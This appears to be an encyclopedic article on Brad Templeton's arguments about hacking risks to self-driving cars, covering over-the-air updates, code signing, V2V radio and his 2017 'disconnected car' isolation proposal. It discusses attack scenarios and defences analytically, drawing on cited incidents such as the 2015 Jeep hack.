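# Brad Templeton on hacking risks to self-driving cars and whole fleets

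## Templeton's background and the 2009 warning about automatic updates

Brad Templeton is a software entrepreneur and writer who uses the term "robocar" for a car that drives itself, with or without passengers. He argues that the gravest security risk of robocars is a fleet-wide attack, in which a single compromise gives an attacker control of many or all of the robocars of one maker or operator. Tampering with one car can hurt the people in and around it, but an attacker who captures the channel through which a manufacturer sends software to all its cars could, in Templeton's view, turn every one of them into a weapon on the same day.

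Templeton worked in networked software before he worked on cars. He founded ClariNet, which published an electronic newspaper over the internet, and sat for two decades on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group where he is now chairman emeritus. His EFF biography also lists two years on Google's self-driving car team, which became Waymo, and advisory work for the delivery-robot company Starship. The Driverless Digest's *Lessons from the Great Waymo Outage of 2025* (2026) lists the robotaxi developers Zoox and Cruise among the other companies he has advised. So he has worked for several of the firms whose products he judges, and he wants the technology to succeed. When a blackout in December 2025 left Waymo cars stranded across San Francisco, he said on KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis* (2026) that, as far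 as he could tell, nobody had really been in danger. His security warnings run counter to the firms' interests, since heeding them would require time and money.

### Updates and signatures

In a robocar, a driving system made up of computers and programs does the work of a driver's eyes, judgement and hands. Sensors feed the computers, some programs identify lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and others choose a path and control the steering, throttle and brakes. Ordinary cars were already partly computerized by 2010, when researchers attacked a current model. Their abstract, which Schneier reproduced in *Automobile Security Analysis*, describes dozens of computers on internal networks. An intruder who got into virtually any of them could circumvent a broad array of safety systems.

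For a long time, carmakers changed such software in the workshop. When the brakes of some 2010 Priuses lagged before applying full stopping power, a dealer installed the corrected program, according to The Independent's *Cars*. An over-the-air update installs software by radio, wherever the car is. Tesla used one to add self-driving functions to its cars. Internet Society's *Tesla's Software Update To Enable Self-Driving Cars Both Delights And Concerns Me* describes a network-security specialist's delight and concern that a company can change how a car drives without touching it.

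A car that accepts software by radio needs a way to reject software from strangers, and code signing provides one. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact contents of the update. The car holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. If anyone alters the file after signing, the check fails. Microsoft's *Today's Fail Open Goat Award goes to* explains that the company's updater works this way and installs only programs that Microsoft has signed. A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved the file, but it doesn't prove that the file is safe or that the person with the key wasn't being blackmailed.

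### The earlier posts on automatic updates

Templeton worried about automatic updates on ordinary computers well before he worried about them in cars. *The giant security hole in auto-updating software*, a post of his that readers were discussing by February 2007, compared an auto-updating program to a copy of the office keys left with the software vendor. He added that the comparison understates the problem, because a burglar with a key can open only one door at a time, while someone who controls an updater can get into every customer's machine at once. He traced the idea to PointCast, an early internet news program with about a million users. He had once asked the manager of the building that housed PointCast's servers how many fingers a mafioso would have to break to get into the server room, and the manager replied that a threat would be enough.

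Others had the same concern. Garfinkel (2006) warned in *The Evil Side of Automatic Software Updates* that vulnerable update mechanisms could help a user's enemies. Fu (2009) recalled that by 2006 students at UMass Amherst had hijacked the nightly update of a McAfee anti-virus product and taken full control of a Mac. Fu also noted that by August 2009 researchers had reportedly built a tool that found insecure updaters automatically.

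Templeton first applied his argument to cars in June 2008, in the essay *Downsides to robocars*. He warned against "monoculture", meaning most cars running the same software, because an attacker who found one flaw could strike millions of cars at once. He also wanted to avoid central control of robocars, almost regardless of the drawbacks, since an enemy might seize it. Yet in *Roadblocks to robocars*, from the same series, he welcomed remote updating because a recall could take place "in moments without the vehicle coming home". In 2009 he recognized that remote updating is itself a form of central control.

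### Recalls, lawyers and the Stanford talk

In late October 2009 Templeton spoke about robocars to a Stanford class on automotive innovation. His host was Sebastian Thrun, the computer scientist who led Google's car project in its early years. Templeton then described their discussion, which began with lawyers rather than hackers, in *Software recalls and quick fixes to safety-critical computers in robocars*.

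If a company discovers a safety fault in its software and has no fix yet, its lawyers may warn that any death from the known fault could bring huge punitive damages. The cautious course is to disable or cripple the cars remotely until a fix is ready. Templeton had pointed out in 2008 that in an ordinary recall, owners mostly take the risk and keep driving, and nobody even discusses pulling every car off the road. Remote control makes that possible. He thought that doing it often would doom the company and then the industry, because the public won't put up with cars that won't start in the morning because of legal advice.

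In the 2008 essay, Templeton cited small planes as a precedent for his legal fear. He wrote that in the decades before the 1980s, almost every small-plane crash in the United States led to a lawsuit, and juries often put some of the blame on the machine. Cessna stopped making small aircraft for a time. Speakers at a later Santa Clara University conference also expected makers to have trouble escaping liability, even for systems built to give the best overall safety record, according to his account in *SCU conference on legal issues of robocars*.

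Thrun proposed patching the software remotely and quickly. That shortens the time during which a company knows of a fault but can't fix it, so its lawyers have less reason to demand a shutdown. Waymo has since taken a similar approach. After the San Francisco blackout, it said in a statement quoted by Slashdot that it was making "fleet-wide updates" so that its cars would handle power failures more decisively. Templeton objected that a channel that can repair every car in moments could also be used to corrupt them all just as quickly, though he never denied that remote patching would work.

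### Twenty million cars

Templeton imagined a car company with 20 million robocars on the road and an automatic update facility. The driving systems might be kept off the open internet and only check from time to time for certified updates, relayed by other, connected parts of the car. But an attacker who could bribe, threaten or hack a way into the update process could still send out a malicious program that every car would accept as genuine. The program could kill passengers and order idle, empty cars to start up, hit other vehicles and run down pedestrians. Templeton put the toll at "tens of millions", worse than a major epidemic or several nuclear bombs.

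That number isn't a very plausible estimate. To cause tens of millions of deaths, 20 million cars would have to kill an average of at least one person each, with every car taking part. Suppose that one car in ten is on the road when the attack begins, with an average of 1.5 people aboard. Even if all 3 million occupants died, at least 17 million more victims would have to be pedestrians or people in other vehicles. Most of the cars would start out parked, many of them in garages. A badly crashed car also couldn't continue the attack, and people would get off the streets once they understood what was happening. Templeton offered no calculation. He presented the case as something to imagine, and conceded that one shouldn't normally go overboard about such "movie plot" threats.

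Templeton later gave a lower figure, writing in his 2017 security proposal, *The "disconnected car" is the right security plan for robocars*, that a cyberwar attack on cars "could possibly kill millions". The security researcher Justin Cappos also spoke of millions of civilian deaths that November, in NYU's *Cyber criminals working for enemy states could 'kill millions'* (2017), though he meant ordinary cars built after 2005. Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch* (2019), which drew on unnamed car-industry engineers, also dealt with ordinary connected cars. According to RCR Wireless, its scenario of a fleet-wide hack at rush hour led to thousands of deaths. These figures describe different cars and different attacks, and their range, from thousands to tens of millions, reflects how little anyone knows about the likely death toll.

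The argument would still work without the top of that range, because it requires only that harm grows with the number of cars on the update channel and that the attacker's effort grows much more slowly. Both assumptions are plausible for a channel that delivers the same file to every car. Even a few thousand deaths in an hour would be a kind of catastrophe that tampering with single cars could not produce.

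### The defences, and what each leaves open

Templeton first proposed requiring signatures from several independent people. A single signer may be a mole, or may give in to torture or the kidnapping of a child, but an attacker would find it much harder to compromise several at once. Templeton had worked out a version for ordinary software in 2007, in which six people each hold a key and any three can approve an update. A genuine fix can then go out even if three signers are unavailable, while a criminal must corrupt three people without any of them raising the alarm. If a signer reports an extortion attempt, the company quickly sends out an order to disregard that key. He also wanted the keyholders to change regularly so that attackers couldn't easily learn who they were, but he recognized that with enough rotation, patient conspirators might collect the keys they needed.

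None of this helps if the software was bad before it reached the signers. Executives who sign an update don't read the code. They trust the programming team, so one malicious programmer can get a trojan (hostile code hidden inside a legitimate program) approved with all the required signatures. Templeton therefore called for a separate team to examine every change in every update and build the finished program itself, rather than accept one from the developers. He admitted that this wasn't common practice. It is also slow and expensive, which is a serious drawback for a company rushing out a safety fix.

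The reviewers can also miss a trojan because they read source code, the text that programmers write, while a car runs the machine instructions that a compiler makes from that text. A corrupted compiler can add a trojan during the translation, so the reviewers find nothing wrong in the source and the signers approve the result. To rule this out, the car company would have to trust the compiler's vendor, the vendor's own tools, and every machine on the networks where people made those tools. When a commenter suggested OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing, Templeton replied that a single flaw anywhere in the system could let an intruder replace the compiler with a doctored copy. He thought open source might even make the copy slightly easier to produce, though by 2017 he was recommending open source tools with security audits. He doubted that anyone could keep the whole chain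 secure against a foreign government: "We will try but the answer is probably not."

That pessimism led him to doubt automatic updating altogether. If each owner has to take part in installing an update, it spreads slowly, and somebody may notice malicious code before it reaches every car. He conceded that owners won't inspect what they install, so the protection comes only from the delay. If an update reached 1 percent of the 20 million cars each day, a program that attacked at once would be exposed after reaching about 200,000 cars, and the company could stop the rest from installing it. But a "logic bomb", code that stays inactive until a set date, could be timed to attack after a hundred days, when the whole fleet had it. Delay helps against that only if somebody is searching the code in the meantime. One commenter, Johnny Abacus, similarly argued that any update with access to a clock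 could cause the catastrophe, whether or not it was automatic.

Delaying updates also slows the good ones. At 1 percent a day, half the fleet would still carry a known and possibly lethal fault after fifty days, and lawyers would again ask for a shutdown. Edge (2009), in *Forcing updates*, reported the same argument among people who look after ordinary computers. They were debating silent, compulsory security fixes, which can halt fast-moving malware and protect people who put off updating, but leave users with little say over what goes onto their machines. A researcher who had studied the problem for the European Commission with Éireann Leverett and Richard Clayton described two known ways to make software fairly secure in a post on Light Blue Touchpaper. One is to patch it constantly, as with phones and laptops. The other, used in safety-critical machinery, is to run simple, well-tested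 code that rarely changes and to keep it off the internet. The choice is harder for robocars because they need software as complex as a laptop's and as dependable as that of safety-critical machinery.

### Overrides, voting and the minder

In the comments under the 2009 post, readers discussed how to protect people once malicious software was already in the car. Glen Raphael proposed an emergency brake lever for passengers and perhaps a joystick for driving slowly on separate software. Templeton liked the idea but said a joystick that worked through the corrupted computer would be useless, so it would need firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that nobody could change remotely. He also noted that an empty car would have no one aboard to pull the lever. A later commenter added that a passenger who slammed on the brakes on a Los Angeles freeway might cause a crash.

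Johnny Abacus suggested borrowing an approach from airliners, in which several different systems would vote on each action and the company would update only one of them at a time. Repeated lost votes would reveal a problem with a newly updated system. Templeton had recommended voting in 2008 to protect against bugs, as in spacecraft whose three computers run programs written by three separate teams. It works there because independent teams seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, but an attacker can make the systems fail together. Templeton answered that the malicious code would behave well until updates had reached a majority of the voters, and then win every vote. Staggered updates give the company more time to find the code, but they also rule out a quick safety fix.

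Templeton put more hope in what he called a "minder", a development of the "watcher" modules in his 2008 essay. This small program sits between the driving system and the car's physical controls, with its own access to the raw sensor data. It blocks plainly unsafe moves, such as hitting a pedestrian when the car has an obvious alternative, or going off a cliff. He suggested stricter rules for vacant cars, which can drive slowly and brake hard because they have no passengers to delay or jolt. The minder could detect whether a car was empty by comparing engine power with acceleration, since a heavier car gains speed more slowly for the same power. The difference is small, as a 75-kilogram passenger adds only 5 percent to the mass of a 1,500-kilogram car. Templeton accepted that a clever attacker might get past a simple minder and still do some damage, and that if the vacancy test failed, the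 original danger would return.

Abacus thought the idea of a minder was backwards, because a program that can always tell safe moves from unsafe ones has already solved the hard part of driving. The rest is little more than satellite navigation that submits its moves to the minder for approval. Templeton replied that a minder doesn't need to plan a route, interpret signs or predict what pedestrians intend, and could let a car run a red light if nobody was in the way. This answers the objection well on planning but less well on perception. *Roadblocks to robocars*, Templeton's own earlier piece, called sensing the core challenge and pedestrians the most important thing to identify, and described deciding what to do afterwards as "comparatively simple". A minder avoids most of those decisions but must still detect pedestrians. It must also do so with code that hardly ever changes, because an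 attacker could exploit routine remote updates to compromise the minder too.

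## The case against radio links between cars, 2013 to 2017

By 2013 Templeton was also criticizing a different kind of radio link, which US regulators wanted to make compulsory. A car would receive messages from every nearby vehicle, whereas a software update comes from one company, whose signature the car can check.

### What the radios were meant to do

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) lets cars send radio messages directly to each other. Vehicle-to-infrastructure communication (V2I) links cars to roadside equipment, such as a traffic light that broadcasts when it will change. American plans for both relied on dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a radio standard derived from wifi.

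The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety rules, wanted V2V in all new cars and light trucks. Under its proposed rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications*, each car would broadcast its speed, heading and brake status, and receive the same data from other cars, over a range of at least 300 metres. Software would work out whether two cars were likely to collide and warn the drivers. NHTSA expected the signals to reach around corners and past other vehicles, so a driver turning left might learn of an oncoming car behind a truck. In a fact sheet, NHTSA estimated that two such warning functions could prevent 400,000 to 600,000 crashes and save 780 to 1,080 lives a year once the whole national fleet had them.

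The agency argued that this would never happen voluntarily, or would take many years, because a V2V radio is useless to its owner until other cars have one. Templeton agreed that this was an obstacle, and in *V2V vs. the paths to a successful networked technology (Part 1)*, from March 2013, he compared V2V with fax. A company with two offices could buy two fax machines and benefit immediately, but drivers can't choose whom they meet on the road. He preferred equipment that helps from the first installation, such as a camera at a dangerous junction that turns every light red when a car runs a red light.

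### From "of course" to doubt

Templeton had once expected more from these links. He wrote *The Motornet* when regulators still hoped to decide on a mandate in 2013. In that essay, robocars try to communicate with every car around them and check certificates to learn which to trust. A robocar that could rely on nearby cars to swerve out of its way would need smaller gaps in traffic. Even then, he treated the radio as an added input, because a robocar has to detect pedestrians who transmit nothing.

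Templeton's 2013 posts, starting in January with *Top Myths of Robocars (and why V2V is not the answer)*, dealt mainly with the poor economics of V2V. NHTSA announced on 3 February 2014 that it planned to require the radios, according to WBUR's *Surprise* (2014). Templeton responded later that month in *US push to mandate V2V radios*. He thought there were better ways to spend the money, but he also wrote that "Robocars will of course use it", because any extra data is good and connecting a radio to a robocar would cost comparatively little.

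Exactly a year after the announcement, the robotics site Robohub published Templeton's essay *Will robocars use V2V at all?* (2015). He now doubted that robocars would listen to radio messages from human-driven cars, even if the law required a radio in every one. His view of the benefits had hardly changed, but he had begun to weigh the danger of receiving messages against them. He still expected robocars to transmit, especially if the law required it, because their messages could help other drivers.

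### Why receiving is the dangerous part

The 2015 argument starts from the well-known point in computer security that many breaches caused by software faults begin in programs that take in outside data, especially those that accept it from anybody. These programs are written to handle messages of a certain length and form. If the programmer forgot to check for messages that break those rules, the excess data may overwrite part of the computer's memory (a buffer overflow), or the program may run some of the data as a command (an injection attack). Either fault can let a stranger take control of the machine.

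Servers run the greatest risk because they have to process whatever messages arrive, while a client connects only to the machines it selects. Web browsers are clients and still have security problems, but only because they visit so many different sites, and a robocar can be much more selective. Templeton advised that it should act only as a client, connect only to places it trusts, and use digital signatures and encryption to confirm that it has reached them. A car that receives V2V becomes a server ("You're a server now", he told a commenter in 2017) and breaks the first two rules as soon as it joins traffic.

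Templeton accepted that engineers could check every V2V message with great care. But he argued that everyone who writes server software tries to do that, and people still find security holes. A car that doesn't receive V2V messages avoids the problem.

Templeton cited as evidence laboratory attacks on ordinary cars through a doctored CD, the built-in phone link of services such as OnStar, and the radio signals from tyre pressure sensors. The tyre sensor attack worried him most because an attacker could use it on a passing car. He acknowledged that few attacks had occurred outside the laboratory.

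NHTSA planned for this danger by proposing firewalls between the V2V unit and the car's other modules. In a car with a human driver, a firewall could confine an intruder fairly well, since the unit only has to sound a warning. But a V2V message is useful to a robocar only if it influences the driving system. A firewall can reject malformed data, but it must let the useful data through to the most dangerous computers in the car. Templeton's objection is therefore much stronger for robocars than for the human-driven cars that NHTSA mainly had in mind.

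### Infection and false reports

An attack through a V2V flaw could also spread from car to car. An attacker who took over one car could use its radio to send the same hostile message to vulnerable cars within range, and each of those could pass it on. The infection would move more slowly than an internet worm, but Templeton still expected it to be "pretty fast". This would give attackers a second way to hit a whole fleet, without bribing or threatening the people who sign updates. Cars whose software lacked the flaw wouldn't be infected, so the damage would depend on how many cars shared a maker or a radio supplier. Templeton gave no figure for the infection's speed and no example of one that had passed between cars.

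A radio can also do harm without anyone hacking it. Templeton imagined children on an overpass with a V2V unit from a junked car. The unit would work as designed and report a stationary vehicle at its own position, which on a map is the traffic lane below. Cars on the road would brake for an obstacle that isn't there. The false messages would carry a valid signature because the unit is genuine.

Honest mistakes might be more common than pranks. Templeton noted that satellite positioning is often inaccurate. A 2016 report by Booz Allen Hamilton for NHTSA examined the position and speed errors that a government trial had allowed. With errors of that size, the system could reliably predict only about 35 percent of collisions, according to the Mercatus Center's *The Department of Transportation's Proposed Vehicle-to-Vehicle Technology Mandate Is Unprecedented and Hasty*, a public comment from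 April 2017. The figure comes from simulations, and the centre was arguing against the mandate, but NHTSA had commissioned the work.

The plan was to guard against false messages with digital certificates, which would show that each message came from an authorized, tamper-proof unit. *The Motornet* had relied on certificates too. By 2015 Templeton thought that V2V's supporters didn't understand how hard such a system is to run, and noted that running one for the web had been difficult for 25 years. NHTSA's proposal also included a way to report misbehaving units. Reports might eventually expose the unit on the overpass, but probably only after the first cars had braked.

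Even with working certificates, if researchers found a vulnerability in Ford's radio units, other cars could ignore every Ford until its owner installed a fix, and lose real warnings, or keep listening to radios that an attacker might control. Templeton asked which course was safe but did not answer. He preferred a car's own sensors because its maker can test them and because they "will not lie to you, not deliberately". That slightly overstates how far sensors can be trusted, since he conceded in his 2017 security proposal that outsiders can fool them.

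### How often the radio would help

Templeton expected about half of all cars to have a radio by 2030 if the mandate went ahead. If the radios were spread evenly, the chance that both cars in an encounter had one would be a half times a half, or 25 percent. He said the true figure would be somewhat higher, because new cars are driven more than old ones.

That calculation suits a regulator who wants to know how many of the nation's crashes V2V could affect. The odds are better for a robocar developer deciding whether to switch on a receiver, because the robocar already has its radio and would hear half of the other cars.

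| Share of cars with a radio | Both cars in a random encounter have one | Other cars that an equipped robocar hears |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 24% (Templeton's forecast for 2025) | about 6% | 24% |
| 50% (his forecast for 2030) | 25% | 50% |
| 90% (the low end of his forecast for 2040) | 81% | 90% |

In the 2015 essay, Templeton supposed that 60 million cars, just under a quarter of the total, would have radios by 2025. That is the correct number to use for a robocar, and he asked whether a developer would accept the security risk to hear from only those cars. But a robocar's sensors would already detect most of them. The radio helps only when a car is out of sight, such as around a blind corner or behind a truck, and is also about to cause trouble. Those situations are rare, which weakens the case for V2V in a robocar more than the shortage of radios does.

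### Relaying through company servers

Templeton wanted robocars to get news from other cars over the mobile phone network, through the car company's servers, which would check it and send it on. A patch of ice or a pothole stays where it is, so a few seconds' delay does no harm, and the warning can reach cars far beyond the range of a roadside radio. Two robocars negotiating over a parking space can also wait. In 2013 he pointed out that a relay can also get a message around a corner that blocks a 5.9-gigahertz signal.

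The drawback is latency, the time a message takes to arrive. In 2015 Templeton wrote that a special effort with the phone companies could bring the delay through their networks well under 20 milliseconds. His 2017 proposal used a longer path, from one car to its company's server, then to another company's server, then to the second car. He wanted the whole trip to take less than 100 milliseconds, and believed few messages needed to arrive in under 200.

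A car at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour, covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds and 6 metres in 200. These distances matter little for a warning to a human driver. The Mercatus comment put a driver's response time at three seconds or more, during which the same car travels at least 90 metres.

Delay matters a great deal in platooning, where cars follow one another very closely and coordinate their speeds by radio. Suppose two cars are travelling 5 metres apart at 30 metres per second and brake equally hard, but the radio message about the braking reaches the second car 100 milliseconds late. The gap between them shrinks to 2 metres. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the second car hits the first. Templeton treated platooning as a special case for this reason.

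In his 2015 essay, Templeton also saw value in cooperative swerving. A robocar with an obstacle ahead could ask the one beside it to move over, and low latency would help. He also thought robocars might trust messages from cars of the same maker, once there were enough of them on the road. False messages would be less likely between such cars, but the cars would also be the most likely to share a flaw, so an infection would spread most easily over these links. Templeton recognized this problem and called for simple messages and close scrutiny.

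He wavered on how firm the rule should be. In early November 2017, he wrote in *V2V/V2I mandate may be dropped, the good and the bad* that he had no objection to developers using direct V2V if they found a secure way to do it. Days later, his "disconnected car" proposal banned robocars from receiving any message directly from other vehicles.

Relaying also has weak points. Templeton measured round trips to Google of about 10 milliseconds in 2015, but over the wired internet. A car in a mobile dead zone receives nothing, and a compromised headquarters server could send false information to every car that relies on it. Dead zones are the smaller problem, because a robocar that is safe on its sensors alone loses only some extra information when a message doesn't arrive.

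### The argument in the 2017 comments

When NHTSA asked for public comments on its proposed rule, Templeton submitted one and expanded it into an essay, "Connected Autonomous Vehicles -- Pick 2". He announced it in a blog post, *The DSRC/V2V/Connected Car Emperor has no clothes*, where a reader named jamesdouma made a better case for V2V than Templeton's post had considered.

The reader proposed a simple beacon that broadcasts a car's state, which might add $20 to the price of a car, or about $200 million a year across the United States. Crashes cost the country about $1 trillion a year, so the beacons would pay for themselves if they prevented one crash in 5,000. NHTSA expected much higher costs, between $135 and $300 per new vehicle and eventually $2.2 billion to $5 billion a year, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOT Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications*.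 Even then, the radios would only have to prevent between one crash in 455 and one in 200. Templeton replied that the first buyers would get nothing for their money, and that the equipment would be out of date by the time enough other people had it, as if a 1995 law had required a mobile phone of that year in every car. His reply explains why nobody would buy a beacon voluntarily, but it doesn't refute the reader's calculation, which is about the benefit to the whole country once the radios are in place.

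On security, a reader, jamesdouma, suggested treating the receiver as one more fallible sensor. Cameras and radar also pick up misleading signals, and a robocar has to weigh each sensor's data by how far it can trust it. Templeton answered that developers can test and certify the sensors in their own cars but have no control over other people's radios. The reader's suggestion helps with much of the problem of false reports. A cautious robocar could slow down a little for a reported stalled car it can't see, then ignore the report once its sensors show an empty lane. The suggestion helps less against infection, because hostile data can exploit a flaw in the receiving software before the car has judged whether to believe the message. A very short message in a fixed format would make such flaws rarer.

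The reader also pointed out that aircraft have used transponders for many years and are popular targets for sabotage, so someone should have found any unfixable weakness by now. Templeton didn't answer this. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because there are far fewer aircraft than cars, and trained crews can usually question their instrument readings.

The hardest objection for Templeton came from jamesdouma, who wrote that all new cars would soon receive software updates by radio, and that this path was much riskier than a beacon receiver. Templeton's own 2009 warning supports the point. Templeton replied that cars don't need to get updates over long distances, because they can drive to a place that delivers the software through a plug or a short-range radio link. His answer is consistent, but it commits him to giving up much of the convenience of over-the-air updates. If a company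 keeps those updates but refuses V2V, it closes only the less dangerous of the two radio paths.

### What became of the mandate

NHTSA had issued an advance notice in August 2014 (Brock and Abate 2014, *NHTSA's Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*) and published the full proposal on 12 January 2017. There was also opposition from industry. According to Intel (2017), the 5GAA, an alliance of car and telecom companies, asked the government not to favour DSRC over cellular radio. Intel supported that position and had its own interest in mobile networks. By November 2017 there were rumours that the government would drop the plan. Templeton welcomed them but did not claim that his comment was responsible.

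NHTSA formally withdrew the proposal six years later, as of 20 November 2023, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023). It cited a newer V2V protocol and a decision about the frequencies by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator. Those reasons fit Templeton's 2014 forecast that DSRC would be seriously obsolete by 2022. They don't bear on his security argument, which was never tested in a compulsory system.

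The FCC kept 30 of the original 75 megahertz for vehicle communications and required a move from DSRC to C-V2X, another form of direct radio between cars, derived from mobile phone networks. In November 2024 it adopted technical rules for C-V2X. The trade group ITS America welcomed them in *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) as a major step towards the government's national deployment plan. Under a 2025 FCC notice, new roadside licences have covered only C-V2X since 11 February 2025, and the remaining DSRC roadside units must stop operating on 14 December 2026.

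The mobile networks that Templeton wanted to use for relaying messages have since gained "sidelink", a 5G mode in which vehicles communicate directly. In a discussion that Brookings (2026) published, a speaker described sidelink and mentioned deer on New England roads as a case where a message can't tolerate much delay. Templeton also liked to mention deer, as road users that will never carry a transmitter. His 2015 objection still applies to sidelink, because a robocar warned about a deer by an unfamiliar car would be accepting a stranger's message.

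## The 2017 "disconnected car" proposal: which attacks spread, and how to isolate the driving system

V2V was only a proposal when Templeton argued against it, but by 2017 many ordinary cars had a mobile data connection. The connection usually went to the infotainment system, the computer that runs the screen, music and navigation. In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that an attacker could go through that computer to reach the brakes.

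### The Jeep and Musk's warning

Academic researchers had demonstrated remote attacks before. In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues reported in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* ways into a modern car through Bluetooth and the mobile phone network. Carmakers dismissed Miller and Valasek's first experiments, on a Toyota and a Ford, because they used a laptop plugged into the car. "We figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely," Miller said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

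They chose to hack Miller's 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Miller (2019) recalled in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* that they first broke into the infotainment system. A gateway chip prevented that system from sending commands to the steering and brakes, but the chip accepted new software without checking who had approved it, so they reprogrammed it. Miller could have attacked any of 1.4 million vehicles across the United States from his living room, as long as the vehicle was on.

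Fiat Chrysler recalled the 1.4 million vehicles that July. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), owners could install the fix themselves or go to a dealer. Two days after the story broke, the company also blocked the attack inside the phone network, which protected cars whose owners did nothing. Fiat Chrysler knew of no malicious attack on its vehicles. In *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*, Schneier (2015) still doubted that security technology could prevent this kind of attack if a car's controls were attached to the internet.

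In July 2017 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told US state governors that a fleet-wide hack was one of the biggest concerns for autonomous vehicles, according to SC Media's *Elon Musk*. He imagined a prankster sending every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island, which he said would be the end of the company. WonderHowTo's *Today's Top News* also quoted him proposing a button for passengers that no software could override, and separate subsystems to keep intruders away from the powertrain and brakes.

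A Chinese security firm had already gained access to the brakes of a Tesla Model S, and Miller wrote that the Tesla's gateway had the same weakness as the Jeep's. Tesla then added code signing. The override button is also limited, because it can hand control only to a passenger who has something to steer with. Miller made a similar point in Dark Reading's *Miller & Valasek* in 2018, saying that the Jeep's driver could at least fight the steering wheel, but people in a car without a wheel or pedals would depend on the car completely.

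### Which attacks spread, and who would launch them

Templeton published his "disconnected car" essay four months after Musk's speech. He judged attacks mainly by how many cars they could reach, and ranked them in a later interview with Tom's Hardware. Internet attacks frightened him most because someone anywhere in the world could compromise many cars at once. Attacks by local radio, such as Bluetooth, DSRC or tyre pressure sensor signals, came next. The attacker has to get near a car, but that car might infect others as it drives around. Physical attacks worried him least because the attacker has to repeat the work on every vehicle.

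Miller, who by then worked on security at the robotaxi developer Cruise, used the same order in a 2019 talk summarized in *Charlie Miller* (McLellan, 2019). But he thought an attack by local radio, with a range of about 30 yards, could reach "a handful of cars" at most. Who is right depends on whether an infected car can transmit whatever infected it. A car with a V2V radio could, because the radio both sends and receives. But a car normally only receives signals from its tyre sensors, so an attack through them would probably stop with the cars near the attacker.

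If every infected car infects one more each day, a single infected car would lead to about a million in 20 days. Real growth would be less regular, and the company might notice the attack in the first week, when it had reached only about a hundred cars.

Templeton was most concerned about an intelligence agency attacking many cars at once, probably on behalf of a country at war. It might try to kill people, but it could also do great damage by shutting down the enemy's cars or destroying public trust in them. Criminals mostly want money, so he expected them to disable cars and demand a ransom, especially from fleet operators. A private owner might have to pay one bitcoin to use the car that day. *Cybersecurity in self-driving cars* (2018), from the University of Michigan's Mcity, gives a hypothetical example with a smaller ransom, in which a text message demands $100 in bitcoin before the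 car will pick up its owner. Templeton thought criminals were less likely to threaten to crash a moving car, because the police and governments would make an extreme effort to find them.

An assassin needs to reach only one car. Templeton suggested that people who fear assassination might insist on manual updates and minimal contact with headquarters, though he warned that manual updates could leave them more vulnerable.

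Templeton designed his proposal to counter a hostile state attacking over the internet, because that attacker is the most capable and could reach the most cars. The same defences should also stop most ransom gangs, which also need to reach many cars and usually have less money and patience. They do less to protect an assassin's target, because someone with physical access to the car can sabotage it by hand. Templeton accepted this limit, noting in the Tom's Hardware interview that ordinary cars have always been vulnerable to a cut brake line or a bomb in the ignition.

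### The rules for isolation

Templeton wanted to reduce the car's attack surface, meaning all the electronic and physical paths an attacker could use to get in. He proposed forbidding any two-way link between the driving system and the infotainment system, the rule that most directly addresses the Jeep attack. Consumer Watchdog found in 2019 that most connected cars still linked the infotainment system both to the internet and to the car's control network. Templeton wanted something close to an air gap, with no wires between the two systems. The driving system would then need its own basic controls for entering destinations and ordering a stop. He admitted that these extra controls were wasteful because passengers would rarely use them.

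Templeton allowed one exception, a one-way stream of data from the driving system, so that the car's screen could show the map, the progress of the trip and any alerts. In the strict version, the screen can't send anything back, even to report missing data, so the driving system has to send extra copies. He was willing to let the screen send very simple signals to start or stop the stream and to request lost data. That would make the display more reliable but restore a small two-way link, which he wanted engineers to scrutinize closely.

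Passengers' phones get no direct link to the driving system either. Templeton advised designers to assume that every phone is already compromised and ready to attack the car. A malicious app could be on thousands of phones, and a direct connection would let it attack the cars too. The drawback is that passengers need a mobile signal to control the car from their phones.

The sensors have their own network, which isn't connected to the car's other systems or the outside world. The sensors use encryption and authentication, so that an intruder's device can't pass itself off as a camera, and they get software updates only through the driving system. Robocar sensors produce far more data than older car networks can carry, so the extra network isn't a great burden. Repairs are harder, because when a mechanic replaces a sensor, the car needs some way to verify that the new one can be trusted, which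 Templeton called "no small problem".

Authentication also can't detect sabotage in a genuine sensor. Templeton gave Tom's Hardware the example of an attacker or corrupt employee at a radar manufacturer who plants malicious code in the radar's firmware. The radar would pass every identity check, and the code would be in every car that used it. That complicates his ranking, because a physical component could spread an attack to an entire fleet. He advised carmakers to vet their suppliers as well as they can, but still be wary of their own components.

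The driving system communicates with the outside only through a single channel to the headquarters server. It discards and logs any data without a correct signature. Because attackers may also get into headquarters, Templeton wanted to limit even signed messages to a few types, in formats that would be hard to abuse, and to demand strong proof of value before anyone added a new type. Cruise had a related rule, according to McLellan's summary of Miller's talk. Its cars made only outbound connections, whereas the Jeep had accepted inbound ones.

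This rule makes outside services less convenient, since a city announcing a road closure must go through each company's servers. It also makes security depend heavily on headquarters. Templeton called this channel the greatest risk of outside compromise if attackers partly controlled headquarters or had its keys. Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* later described how a well-meaning hacker had exploited flaws in Tesla's servers to gain control of the company's entire fleet. An air gap inside each car would not prevent this kind of attack.

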